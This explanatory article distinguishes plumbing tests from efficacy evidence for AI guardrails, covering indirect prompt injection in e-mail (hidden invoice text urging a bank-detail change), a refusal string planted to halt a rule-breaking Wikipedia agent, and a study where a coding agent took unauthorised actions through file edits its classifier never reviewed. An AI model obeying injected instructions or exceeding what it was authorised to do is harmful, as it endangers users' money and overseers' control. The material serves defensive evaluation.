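# Plumbing Tests and Efficacy Evidence in Claims About AI Safeguards

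## What is a plumbing test, and how does it differ from evidence that a safeguard works?

AI safeguards are measures meant to stop people from misusing or hijacking an AI system. When a company that builds or deploys such a system reports that it has tested a safeguard, it may mean either of two things. It may have checked that the safeguard is in place, that it receives the traffic it should, and that the rest of the software acts on its output. This is a plumbing test, named after the programmers' term for the connections between a system's parts. Or the company may have had someone attack the system and counted how often the attacks got through. A good result is efficacy evidence, which shows that the safeguard stops attacks by a stated attacker on a stated system. A safeguard can pass every plumbing test and still fail against a moderately determined attacker, so readers need to know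 which kind of test the company ran.

### An e-mail assistant and its attackers

The distinction matters most for AI agents. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a model connected to tools, which are ordinary software functions that can search a mailbox, fetch a web page, send a message or change a record. The agent's program gives the model the user's request and any material the task needs. The model replies with an answer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, repeating this until the task is done.

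A model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one run of text, and attackers exploit this. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in the model's input to make it act against its user. The injection is indirect when the instructions arrive in a web page, an e-mail, a file or a tool's result, so the attacker needs no direct access to the agent. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes web pages as an untrusted route into models because site owners, contributors and outsiders can all embed instructions in them. E-mail is even more exposed, since anyone who knows an address can write to it.

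For example, a company's accounts staff might use an e-mail assistant that summarises the morning's mail, drafts replies and can prepare a change to a supplier's bank details. An attacker sends an invoice containing text visible to the model but not to the human reader, which instructs the assistant to list a change of bank details as an urgent task. Attackers already do roughly this. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda described an invoice e-mail of this type. Barracuda also analysed a campaign whose messages combined a conventional lure for the person (a password-protected attachment) with hidden instructions for the assistant. If the person overlooked the message, the assistant's summary could present it as legitimate or urgent. *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* (Underhill, 2026)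 reports that researchers at another firm, Permiso, found that text planted in e-mails could alter the summaries Microsoft's Copilot produces.

The company can defend its assistant in several ways, and most products combine them. Prompting takes the least work: the developer adds standing instructions telling the model to treat the contents of e-mails as information and never as orders. Training changes the model itself so that it gives the user's instructions priority over text that merely looks like an instruction. Filtering adds a guardrail, which is a separate classifier or rule that screens inputs, outputs or actions. Permission checks are ordinary code that limits what the assistant may do, whatever the model produces. For example, the code could block any change to bank details until a named employee approves it. Isolation separates the part of the assistant that reads untrusted mail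 from the part that has access to powerful tools, or runs the whole agent in a sandbox, a closed environment containing little that it could damage.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, groups detection, training and the marking of data together as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. The NCSC would rather have designers treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", an assistant that outsiders can always talk into something, and plan accordingly. SecurityBrief UK reports that in practice this means controlling which internal systems the AI component can reach and which actions it can trigger. Google, which sells its own e-mail assistant, is no more hopeful of a final fix. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt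 injections*, Gavish (2026) says indirect injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve'" and move on from.

### Four things that pass for proof

Suppose the company buys a guardrail. The assistant's program sends the text of each incoming message to the guardrail, which returns "allow" or "block". If it returns "block", the program quarantines the message so that the model never receives it.

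A plumbing test of this arrangement needs no real attack. The tester sends a harmless message that the guardrail has been set up to block, then checks whether the guardrail received the whole message, including the parts a human reader would not see, whether it returned "block", and whether the message stayed out of the model's input. The program may pass along only the visible text, skip the guardrail for calendar invitations, or log "block" and still send the message to the model. Developers usually automate a set of such tests, called an integration suite, and run it whenever the software changes. A pass is evidence that the guardrail is connected correctly, but not evidence of how it would judge a message that had not been arranged beforehand.

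Efficacy evidence starts from a threat model, which describes the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources. For the assistant, the attacker might be an outsider who wants a supplier's bank details changed, can e-mail the accounts department, cannot see the guardrail's code and will spend a week trying. Testers then take the role of that outsider and attack the assistant as staff actually use it. The result holds for that attacker, but may be different for someone who has a copy of the guardrail to practise on.

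Buyers often receive weaker evidence that resembles efficacy evidence. One common example is a score on a static test, which uses a fixed set of attacks chosen without regard to the defence being tested. The guardrail might, for instance, block 490 of 500 stored injection messages. This is more informative than a plumbing test because the messages are real attacks or close imitations. But the messages do not change when they fail, whereas an attacker can revise a failed attack in response to the particular defence, which is called an adaptive attack.

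The other substitute is a record of performance in use, such as a guardrail that has screened two million messages with no successful injection that the company knows of. How much such a record shows depends on who was attacking and whether anyone would have noticed a successful attack. Google scanned public web pages for injections in the spring of 2026, and its researchers, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, "did not observe significant amounts of advanced attacks". They inferred that attackers had not yet put published research to use at scale. If that is right, a guardrail could have gone through those months without an incident while facing almost no competent attackers. The scan left out social media and provides little evidence about e-mail, where Barracuda did find a working campaign but did not say how widespread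 it was.

### Two rates

Testers usually report attack results as an attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of either attack attempts or attack goals that succeed. The two measures can give very different figures. Suppose a tester picks ten goals for the e-mail assistant, such as changing a supplier's bank details or forwarding a contract to an outside address, and makes ten attempts at each. If five of the 100 attempts succeed, the ASR by attempt is 5%. The ASR by goal is 50% if the five successes fell on five different goals, and 10% if they all fell on the same goal. A buyer therefore needs to know whether a reported ASR counts attempts or goals.

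The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs or actions that a safeguard wrongly blocks. If a guardrail sees 1,000 ordinary messages and quarantines 20, its false positive rate is 2%. At that rate, a department that receives 5,000 ordinary messages a day would have 100 of them quarantined, including some invoices. The false positive rate and the ASR should be reported together because either one can be made perfect at the expense of the other. For example, a guardrail that blocks every message has an ASR of zero but a false positive rate of 100%.

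Harmless text that resembles an attack is also common. False detections swamped the early results of Google's scan, and many came from research papers, educational blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. At the company in the example, a guardrail with the same weakness would quarantine the security team's own warnings.

### The EICAR file

This confusion arose decades earlier with antivirus software, over a 68-character file. Members of CARO, an informal group of antivirus researchers, created the file in the early 1990s for EICAR, the European Institute for Computer Antivirus Research. It is a working program that only prints a line identifying itself, but antivirus companies agreed that their products would flag it as though it were a virus.

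According to EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile*, which credits Paul Ducklin as the original author, ordinary users of antivirus software kept asking researchers for viruses so they could check that they had set the software up correctly, rehearse their procedures, or show colleagues what an alert looked like. EICAR compares using a real virus for this to lighting a fire in the office dustbin to see whether the smoke detector works. Several vendors had their own test files, but other vendors' products ignored them. The common file uses only characters found on a keyboard, so that a helpdesk operator could read it over the phone to a customer, who typed it into a text editor and waited for the alarm.

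Used this way, the file is a good plumbing test. In *Giving the EICAR Test File Some Teeth*, written at Microsoft, Abrams (1999) describes putting copies inside compressed archives, giving them unusual file extensions and embedding them in office documents to learn where a scanner looked. He also used test detections to trace where alerts went. One trial exposed a fault at least as well as any collection of real viruses would have. He had set a product to notify "the administrator", and the alert went to a colleague elsewhere in the company who happened to be logged on under that name.

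Abrams also warned that a scanner with virus definitions four years out of date would still flag the file, but would probably miss every macro virus in existence. Macro viruses, which spread through office documents, were then a leading threat. At least one product kept its EICAR definition in a separate file, so detecting the test file did not even show that the definitions for real viruses were present.

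Testers used the EICAR test file to compare antivirus products anyway. Harley, Myers and Willems (2010), in *Test Files and Product Evaluation*, attribute this partly to access. Established testing laboratories exchanged virus samples with the industry through trusted channels. Newcomers had no such channel, but they could get the EICAR file, which was free, legal and had "test" in its name. In 2003 someone posting to security mailing lists changed three letters in the line the file prints and ran nine scanners on the result. Six did not react, which the poster took as a sign of crude technology. In 2010 presenters at EICAR's own conference in Paris made a similar argument from altered and disguised copies. But an altered copy is harmless and no longer the agreed file, so vendors were losing marks when their scanners correctly followed the specification and ignored it.

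The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include security vendors and testers, set out the objection formally in *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016), first adopted in February 2012. To recognise the EICAR test file, a product need only check that the first 68 characters match, that the whole file is no longer than 128 characters, and that anything after the match is blank space. Products also catch real malware by other means, such as watching what a program does or running it in a sandbox, and this check tests none of them. AMTSO therefore says of a product that detects the file, "It doesn't even prove it detects any real viruses." Failure to detect the file is no more informative about a product's quality, because no rule requires products to support it. AMTSO would have preferred the name "EICAR installation check file" but did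 not expect anyone to adopt it.

The same paper describes an attempt at a better test called Spycar, a set of harmless programs that imitated the behaviour of spyware. Its makers compared the EICAR file to a smoke detector's test button and Spycar to a simulated fire. The idea was sound enough, but the programs were fixed and public, and vendors wrote detections that recognised the programs themselves. After that, a good result no longer showed that a product could detect the behaviour.

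A record of use can mislead in the same way. A co-author of the Harley paper used to receive weekly summaries from a contractor that ran an e-mail scanner, and they listed tens of thousands of EICAR detections. The figure was worthless as a count of threats stopped, and the reports did not separate the contractor's own checks from those of its customers.

Attackers also used the EICAR test file, starting a worm known as Bat/Bwg.a with its 68 characters. Many products reported the worm as the harmless test file. Largely to prevent this, EICAR tightened the definition in 2003, adding the limits on length and trailing characters.

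### Anthropic's refusal string

AI developers have had a close counterpart in a fixed string that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gave in its documentation in 2025. Sending the string always triggered a refusal, so developers could check that their applications handled refusals correctly. Anthropic runs classifiers that check a model's answer as it streams to the customer's application. When they detect a policy violation, the answer stops partway and carries a code marking it as a refusal. The application then has to deal with the unfinished text, show the user an explanation, and remove the offending turn from the conversation, or every later request will be refused too. According to Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, the string was practical because developers could produce a refusal every time without writing a prompt that really broke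 the rules.

An application that passed this check had shown that it detected a refusal and recovered from it. This is useful because refusals are easy to miss. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that they arrive as successful responses, so monitoring that counts only errors will not register them. The check did not show whether the classifiers would recognise a dangerous request, because the string, like the EICAR file, triggered a response by prior agreement.

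The string also worked for anyone who could get it in front of the model. Frichette lists form fields, stored documents, tool results and shared conversations as ways to do so. In the e-mail assistant, one message containing the string could have halted the morning's summary. If the program kept that message in the conversation history, every later summary would have halted too, until someone cleared the history. Some people used the string openly. In *Blocking Claude*, Aphyr describes adding it to every page of a personal blog to keep Claude from reading the blog.

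The best-documented case comes from Wikipedia. In March 2026, as The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* recounts, volunteer editors discovered that a Claude-based agent was writing articles against the site's rules. One of them posted the string where the agent would read it, and the agent stopped responding. *The Refusal String Attack* (2026), a post that the agent itself produced, reports that finding the cause took twelve hours because the halted sessions looked from outside like any other failed job. The post compares the string to the EICAR file but notes a difference: "EICAR you run yourself. This one you find on a talk page." In the case of the Bat/Bwg.a worm, however, a stranger had also used the test signal for their own purposes, so the contrast is less sharp than it sounds.

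When an editor tried the string again some days later, nothing happened. The agent's operator had apparently changed the code, and the post says that the program now replaced the string before the model could see it. This change did not improve how the agent would handle a refusal triggered by real content, and it removed the easiest way to test that. Frichette reports that by May 2026 Anthropic had disabled the string for everyone. Anthropic still instructs developers in its documentation to detect refusals and reset the conversation, but by November 2026 the page no longer included a string for testing whether their code does this.

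## What does a passed integration suite prove?

A passed integration suite shows that a safeguard's connections worked for the messages in the suite, in the software version the developers tested. This is good evidence that the software will call the safeguard when ordinary traffic arrives by the same routes, but not that the safeguard will detect an attack.

### The links a suite can check

For the e-mail assistant and its guardrail, a suite can check five links:

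1. The program has loaded the guardrail, in the intended version and with the intended settings.
2. Every route by which text reaches the model, or by which the model reaches a tool, passes through the guardrail.
3. The program obeys the guardrail's verdict.
4. If the guardrail times out or crashes, the program holds the message. Engineers call this failing closed. A program that lets the message through has failed open.
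5. The program logs what happened, so that staff can later find out what the guardrail blocked and what it allowed.

Settings are easy to get wrong without anyone noticing. Many guardrails have a trial mode that records verdicts but blocks nothing, and someone has to remember to turn it off. Similarly, Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns administrators that a file can be labeled "Highly Confidential" even though no rule governing Microsoft's Copilot assistant uses that label.

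Routes are harder to test, because the tester has to know all of them. Vendors sometimes document the gaps. In 2025 Microsoft stated in its documentation that the content filter on its Azure AI Foundry service did not cover audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech into text. If the e-mail assistant used Whisper there to transcribe voicemail attachments, that step would have no filter, and the transcript would need a separate check before it was added to the model's input.

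A program can also mishandle a verdict it receives. The 2025 version of Anthropic's page on refusals listed three ways its service handled them, so an application written to recognise only one could have missed the others. And if other software alters a request after the guardrail has approved it, the approval no longer covers what will run.

Designers choose separately at each point whether a system fails closed. In the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's documentation, when the review runs on a server and returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies the action. But if the classifier is unavailable when a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts for part of a task) finishes its work, the main agent still receives the subagent's report, with a note to verify the work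 first. A suite therefore has to specify the expected behaviour at each point.

### A suite for the e-mail assistant

A short suite covering the five links might look like this, where MARKER is a harmless phrase that the guardrail has instructions to block:

```
1. LOADED
   ask the running guardrail for its version and mode
   expect the approved version, in "block" mode

2. ROUTES
   for each place in: visible text, hidden text, attachment,
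                      calendar invitation, result of a tool:
       put MARKER there and send it through
       expect the guardrail's input to contain MARKER

3. OBEYED
   for each item in test 2:
       expect "block", and no MARKER in the model's input
   send the same items without MARKER
       expect "allow", and the text in the model's input

4. FAILS CLOSED
   make the guardrail answer late, then crash, then return nonsense
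   expect the program to hold the message each time

5. LOGGED
   expect one log entry per item, giving the sender, the route,
   the guardrail's version and the verdict
```

The harmless items in the third test are controls. Without them, a program that had stopped delivering any mail would pass. Bertram uses the same precaution to test a different Microsoft rule, which stops Copilot from sending a prompt to an outside search engine when the prompt contains something like a credit card number. In *Stop Copilot Web Searches from Leaking Sensitive Data* (2026), the administrator enters one prompt that should trigger the rule and one that should not, then checks the audit log to confirm that the rule fired. The log is needed because Copilot still answers the first prompt using the company's own documents, and a tester who expected a refusal would wrongly conclude that the rule was off. For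 the rule on confidential files, Bertram also records Copilot's answer before the policy exists and repeats the prompt afterwards. If the answer changes, the policy is the likely cause.

Anthropic's documentation describes a similar check for Claude Code. The user turns on a debugging log, has the agent fetch a harmless web page, and searches the log for a line that records a request to the classifier and names the model that served as classifier. If the line is missing, the user has to find out whether the server is doing the review, auto mode is off, or an existing permission rule settled the request first. Seeing the page load would not be enough to tell these cases apart.

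### A stub passes the same tests

Suppose someone replaces the guardrail with a stub, a small program that gives prearranged answers. The stub reports the approved version number, returns "block" for any text containing MARKER and returns "allow" for everything else. It would not stop any real attacks, but it passes the whole suite because the program around it is unchanged and still holds messages when no verdict arrives.

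Adding more test messages would not solve the problem, because a stub that looks up the right verdict for each message would still pass. This can happen without bad faith. Developers often use stubs in their tests because a real classifier is slow, costs money to run and may give different verdicts on the same text. If nobody notices that the test configuration still uses the stub, the suite can pass without ever calling the product that the company bought. Some real products also work much like a stub, such as a guardrail that searches for a few dozen known phrases.

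Two properly connected products can also differ greatly in quality. *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (2026), by Rob Geada of the software company Red Hat, compared two working guardrails in the same framework, NeMo Guardrails, on the same mixture of risky and harmless prompts. The first searched for suspicious wording with hand-written patterns and blocked 16.5% of the risky prompts. The second, a small trained classifier, blocked 82.3%. Their false positive rates were similar, at about 3% and 2%. Both would have passed an integration suite, because both received the prompts and returned verdicts in the same way. The test used a static set of prompts from public collections, so these block rates might not hold against an adaptive attack.

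### What a pass does to the odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, gives the size of the effect. Before seeing any tests, a buyer might think there is a 20% chance that the guardrail is not properly connected, a 50% chance that it is connected but weak, and a 30% chance that it is connected and strong. An unconnected guardrail passes, say, 2% of the time, perhaps because the developers tested a different copy of the program from the one customers use. A connected guardrail passes 98% of the time, whether it is weak or strong, and fails the other 2% because of accidents such as a slow network.

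The buyer finds the probabilities after a pass by first multiplying each starting probability by the matching chance of passing. The results are 0.004, 0.49 and 0.294, which add up to 0.788. Dividing each result by that total gives the third column of figures below. The same calculation with the chances of failing gives the last column.

| | Before the suite | Chance of passing | After a pass | After a failure |
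|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not connected | 20% | 2% | 0.5% | 92% |
| Connected, weak | 50% | 98% | 62% | 5% |
| Connected, strong | 30% | 98% | 37% | 3% |

A pass nearly eliminates the possibility that the guardrail is not connected, and a failure makes that the obvious explanation. A pass also raises the probability that the guardrail is strong from 30% to 37%, which a salesperson could present as support for the product. But the probability that it is weak rises in the same proportion, so the odds of a weak guardrail against a strong one stay at 5 to 3.

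This result does not depend on the starting figures, which are invented. A pass multiplies the odds of a weak versus a strong safeguard by the ratio of their chances of passing, and 98% divided by 98% is 1. Running the suite every night for a year would not change the odds.

A pass may be indirect evidence of quality, since careful companies might both write thorough suites and choose better guardrails, but the effect is probably small. If weak guardrails passed only 90% of the time because careless companies tended to install them, the odds would move from 5:3 to about 4.6:3. A buyer would learn more by asking about the company's habits directly.

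### Faults of connection

The 20% in the example may look high for a competent supplier. Nobody appears to have published a real rate, but faults of this kind occur at large companies with mature products.

Companies can set a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that keeps Microsoft 365 Copilot from processing any message or document with a confidential label. In early 2026, Copilot was summarising labelled e-mails despite these rules. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers first reported the problem on 21 January. In an advisory dated 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders did not seem to be affected. The labels and the customers' rules were correct, and no attacker was involved.

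The article describes an obvious test, in which its author sent a message labelled confidential about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and then asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the contents. Microsoft's repair had already reached the author's account by then. The same test would probably have failed a few weeks earlier, because sent messages are stored in Sent Items, and the article asks why Microsoft's own testing had not included something so easy.

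The damage seems to have been limited. Microsoft told ITPro that nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorised to see, because the user had written the messages (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). The notice also appeared on a support dashboard for health service staff in England, and GMX reports that the service said the fault had not exposed any patient information. Still, the rule that customers had bought to keep an AI system away from certain text did not work for at least two weeks.

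Logs can fail in the same way. In August 2025 the security researcher Zack Korman described how to get Copilot to use a file's contents without the file's name appearing in the audit record. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) explains that an audit event existed but lacked the name. A suite that only counted log entries would have passed, which is why the fifth test above lists what each entry must contain. Microsoft reportedly fixed the fault on 17 August and chose not to notify customers (AI Incident Database, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Allegedly Allowed File Access Without Audit Log Entry*). A customer without its own test might never have learned that its records had gaps.

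Repairs do not always last. In September 2025 Datadog Security Labs, the research group of a monitoring company, told Microsoft that its tool for building AI agents, Copilot Studio, was failing to log four kinds of administrative action that its documentation listed as logged. Microsoft fixed all four in October, and Datadog confirmed the repairs by retesting. Later, Copilot Studio was again failing to log two of the four consistently. An integration suite can catch such a relapse, but customers of an online service may not know when the supplier has changed something, so they have to run their tests on a schedule rather than after each change.

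### When the gap is in the design

An integration suite checks software against someone's list of how it should behave. If the list omits a route, or deliberately exempts one, every test can pass while a large share of traffic goes unexamined.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found such a gap in Claude Code's auto mode. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent's actions run at once if they only read information, if the user has approved them in advance, or if they edit files inside the user's project. Anthropic reasons that a programmer can review these edits through version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file. Most other actions, including commands typed into the command line, go to the classifier first.

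Ji and colleagues wrote 128 prompts asking the agent to do routine maintenance: cancel computing jobs, clear stored files, delete old branches of code or restart services. The prompts made the user's intention clear but only partly specified the action's exact targets, reach or risk. The agent was allowed to change some items but not similar ones beside them. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and 93 of them (36.8%) were file edits that the classifier never reviewed.

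The test environment used ordinary files inside the project to keep records of jobs and stored files. When the agent could not find the usual command for cancelling a job, it cancelled the job by editing its record directly. Ji and colleagues confirmed from the logs that none of these edits had triggered a call to the classifier. They stress that the agent was using the tool available to it, not trying to evade the check.

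By their count, 142 of the 253 actions went beyond what the user had authorised, and 115 of those ran anyway. The classifier never received 51 of the 115, and it reviewed and allowed the other 64. A plumbing test could have found the 51 but not the 64. The classifier blocked 27 of the 91 unauthorised actions it reviewed. If Anthropic had also sent it the 51 edits and it had blocked the same share of them, it would have stopped about 15 more, and about 100 of the 142 would still have run.

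These rates do not describe ordinary use. Ji and colleagues designed the tasks to be difficult, ran them in April 2026 with a single model in simulated environments, and included no attacks. They also used another AI model to judge which actions were unauthorised, though it agreed with a human on 44 of the 50 cases they checked. The coverage figure is more reliable because it depends only on which tool the agent used, but it too would differ in a project whose files contained only program code.

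Anthropic had described the exemption openly, so a suite written from its design would have passed when file edits skipped the classifier. To find the gap, a tester has to start from an effect, such as a cancelled job, and try every tool that could produce it. According to Anthropic's current documentation, edits in the working directory are still exempt, except in a set of protected locations. The documentation also describes a related gap that the company has closed. Before version 2.1.236, a user's blanket approval of the Monitor tool stayed in force in auto mode, so commands sent through it ran without review, even though the same commands sent directly would have gone to the classifier.

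The e-mail assistant could have the same weakness. Its program might require a named employee's approval whenever the assistant uses the tool for changing bank details, and a test of that tool would pass every time. But if the assistant can also edit the spreadsheet that the accounts department uses to make payments, an attacker could get it to change the bank details there without approval.

### Putting real attacks in the suite

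A developer could accept this but reply that a suite need not use harmless markers. It could contain 200 real injection messages and require the guardrail to block every one. A pass would then seem to be evidence of efficacy.

Passing an integration suite on the first run is some evidence that a guardrail is strong. Suppose the odds of weak to strong are 5 to 3 before the test, and that a strong guardrail has a 90% chance of passing and a weak one a 30% chance. After a pass, the odds are 1.5 to 2.7, so the guardrail is nearly twice as likely to be strong as weak. This evidence applies to attackers who send the test messages or similar ones. Such attackers are worth stopping, since Google's scan of public web pages suggested that few of the people planting injections there were doing anything advanced.

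But developers run an integration suite repeatedly to decide whether a version can be released, and when a version fails, they change the guardrail until it passes. The quickest change is to add the missed messages to the guardrail's block list or its training data. Before long, weak and strong guardrails on sale both have a close to 100% chance of passing, and a buyer who sees only the pass is back at odds of 5 to 3. A weak guardrail patched this way is like the stub with 200 more entries in its list. Spycar, the imitation spyware, lost its value as a test in the same way.

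A classifier retrained on the messages it missed may learn to catch others like them, which would improve a weak guardrail, or it may only memorise those messages. The suite passes in both cases, so the buyer cannot tell from the pass which kind of repair the developers made.

Real attack samples still belong in the suite because they can catch regressions. If an update stops the guardrail from blocking a message it blocked last month, the developers should find out before their customers do. The useful evidence of efficacy is the score from the first run, before anyone fixed anything, but developers seldom keep it.

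## What do benchmark scores published by vendors measure?

A vendor's benchmark score measures how well a guardrail, at one setting, separated attacks from harmless text in one stored set of prompts. The score can be as informative as the first run of an integration suite, but only if the developers had not already tuned the guardrail on those or similar prompts.

### How a benchmark is built

To build a guardrail benchmark, a tester collects attack prompts and harmless prompts, labels each one and runs them all through the guardrail. Many guardrails return a number for each prompt, say between 0 and 1, so the tester needs a threshold above which a prompt counts as an attack. The tester then picks a metric that summarizes thousands of right and wrong verdicts in one figure.

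According to Lakera, which sells a guardrail called Lakera Guard, its Prompt Injection Test (PINT) benchmark has 3,007 inputs, all in English. The attacks come from public datasets and from Lakera's database, which includes entries by players of its online prompt injection game, Gandalf. The harmless inputs are chat messages, public documents and "hard negatives", which contain words or patterns common in injections.

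*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports that most evaluations of injection detectors give a single figure, typically F1. F1 combines recall, the share of attacks that the guardrail flags, with precision, the share of its alarms that are real attacks. It is calculated as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. Recall depends only on the attacks in the collection, and the false positive rate depends only on the harmless prompts. Precision, and therefore F1, also depends on how many of each the tester included.

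Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs. A tester runs it on a benchmark with equal numbers of attacks and harmless inputs, then a company deploys it on a service that receives 100 attacks and 1,000,000 harmless inputs a day.

| | Benchmark | One day of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,000 | 100 |
| Harmless inputs | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| True alarms | 950 | 95 |
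| False alarms | 10 | 10,000 |
| Precision | 99% | 0.9% |
| F1 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Accuracy | 97% | 99% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but fewer than 1% of its alarms on the service are real. For half of them to be real, its false positive rate would have to be about one in 10,000. Accuracy, the share of all inputs sorted correctly, hides this problem because it rises to 99% on the service. A detector that never raised an alarm would score 99.99% there.

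How much the false alarms matter depends on what happens to them. If staff have to review every alarm, 10,000 a day would make the detector useless. If the service blocks the input and the user can rephrase it, the company may accept inconveniencing 1% of its users. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, a comparison of 14 guardrails, treats recall as the critical metric on the grounds that missing harmful content is worse than raising a false alarm. But a guardrail can achieve perfect recall, like a perfect ASR, by blocking everything.

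The same arithmetic applies to published scores. *Alice AI Security Benchmark Report Summary* (Johnston, 2025) gives results for six detectors on more than 28,000 prompts. One of the detectors is sold by Alice, the company that ran the test. It had a precision of 89%, a recall of 82.6% and a false positive rate of 5.4%, which together imply that about 35% of the prompts were attacks. With the traffic in the example, the same detector would raise about 83 true alarms and 54,000 false ones, so its precision would be about 0.15%.

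### Which prompts count as harmless

The difficulty of the harmless prompts matters as much as their number. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) criticises several popular public datasets because their harmless samples are often greetings or simple factual questions. A guardrail can let all of these through and still block ordinary work requests.

Shire and Kim tested detectors on harmless prompts about security-related subjects, which they took from public collections. One detector had an F1 above 0.98 on prompts held out from its training pool, but it flagged about a third of the harmless prompts. Shire and Kim chose these prompts to provoke false alarms, so the result is not an estimate of the false alarm rate in everyday traffic.

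A different threshold would not have solved the problem. Shire and Kim trained three detector designs, each five times from different random starting points, and tried thresholds from 0 to 1. No threshold gave an F1 of at least 0.95 while flagging 10% or fewer of the harmless security prompts. At that F1, the lowest rates averaged between 23% and 28%, depending on the design. The threshold that looked best during development also varied from 0.01 to 0.904 across the five versions of one design. A buyer therefore needs to know which threshold produced a published score and whether the product ships with it.

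Benchmark scores also depend on how the prompts are labelled. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), none of whom works for a guardrail vendor, compared 33 systems from 17 developers. Some were guardrails and others were general-purpose models instructed to act as guardrails. The researchers labelled harmless requests as harmless even when a jailbreak technique surrounded them, because they wanted to test whether a system recognises harmful intent. On their jailbreak datasets, Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the attacks and flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts. Lakera could fairly reply that a customer may want to block any prompt that uses a jailbreak technique, whatever it asks for. If such prompts were labelled as attacks, many of the false positives would count as correct detections.

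Lakera's sales page, *Advanced Prompt Defense for GenAI Applications*, advertises a PINT score of 97.7% and a false positive rate of 0.16%. On two prompt-injection datasets, Waibl and colleagues measured a detection rate of 95.6% and a false positive rate of 14.4% for the same product. Their false positive rate is 90 times the advertised one, but both could be right. The advertised rate may come from customers' traffic, most of which probably looks nothing like an attack, but the page does not describe the harmless inputs used to calculate it. The versions tested may also have differed.

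The length and type of text can matter even more. *LongPIBench* (2026) tests detectors on long documents, where a few words may be planted in pages of ordinary text. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged 41% of the harmless inputs in a task on screening CVs, 75% in one on reviewing papers and 95% in one on summarising e-mails. In Alice's test, a detector of the same name flagged only 7%. In the paper-reviewing task, three of the nine detectors in *LongPIBench* flagged everything and two flagged nothing, to the nearest percent, so these five did not distinguish attacks from harmless text. The test used synthetic documents and a single attack method, so the rates may differ in a real inbox. Still, a company choosing a guardrail for its e-mail assistant would learn more from a test like this than from one on short chat messages.

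### Prompts the guardrail has seen before

If the developers trained a guardrail on some of the benchmark's prompts, its score partly reflects memorization. The usual precaution is to pool several datasets, shuffle them and hold back a portion for testing. But the held-back prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts and often closely resemble them. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites work in which this method gave scores several points higher than testing on a dataset left out of training entirely.

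Overlap can also arise when nobody has trained on the test prompts. In the first run of BELLS-O, a small model from Mistral won by a wide margin, detecting about 97% of harmful content. Waibl and colleagues became suspicious because another Mistral model had generated the synthetic part of the dataset. They used a model from outside the test to paraphrase those 380 harmful samples. The winner's score dropped to 94%, and no other system's score changed materially. They think the winner had picked up on statistical traces of the other Mistral model's writing.

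Lakera has promised never to train Lakera Guard directly on the inputs in PINT, and it keeps the dataset private so that competitors cannot train on them either. But some of PINT's attacks come from Lakera's database and from Gandalf, and Lakera says its product's capabilities draw on both sources. Lakera Guard could therefore have an advantage over competitors on PINT even if Lakera keeps its promise.

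Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tried to measure how familiarity with the prompts affects guardrail performance. He tested ten publicly available guardrail models on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. Of the prompts, 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. The public attacks tended to ask for something openly harmful, while many of the new ones presented the request as part of business or research.

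The best scorer overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%, but the 3.3 8B version fell 37.9 points, from 84.8% to 46.9%.

A guardrail's score on new prompts is more useful to a buyer than the size of its drop from public prompts. Young concludes that buyers should judge guardrails primarily by how well they generalise, and suggests that the smaller IBM model, with a gap of 6.5 points, may be the better choice where new attacks are likely. His figures give little support for this. The smaller model's gap was small because it was already wrong almost half the time on the public prompts. On the new prompts it beat the larger IBM model by less than three points, well within the margin of error of about eight points that Young gives for that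 set. The larger model was far better on everything else.

The public and new prompt sets also contain different proportions of harmless prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, but only ten of the new ones were, so a guardrail that rarely blocks anything would lose accuracy on the new set even if the new attacks were no harder. This is apparently what happened to Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B, whose accuracy fell by 26 points. Young's totals imply that it caught about 22% of the public attacks and between 19% and 27% of the new ones. By the same calculation, Qwen3Guard still did much worse on the new attacks, catching between 29% and 36% of them compared with about 90% of the public ones.

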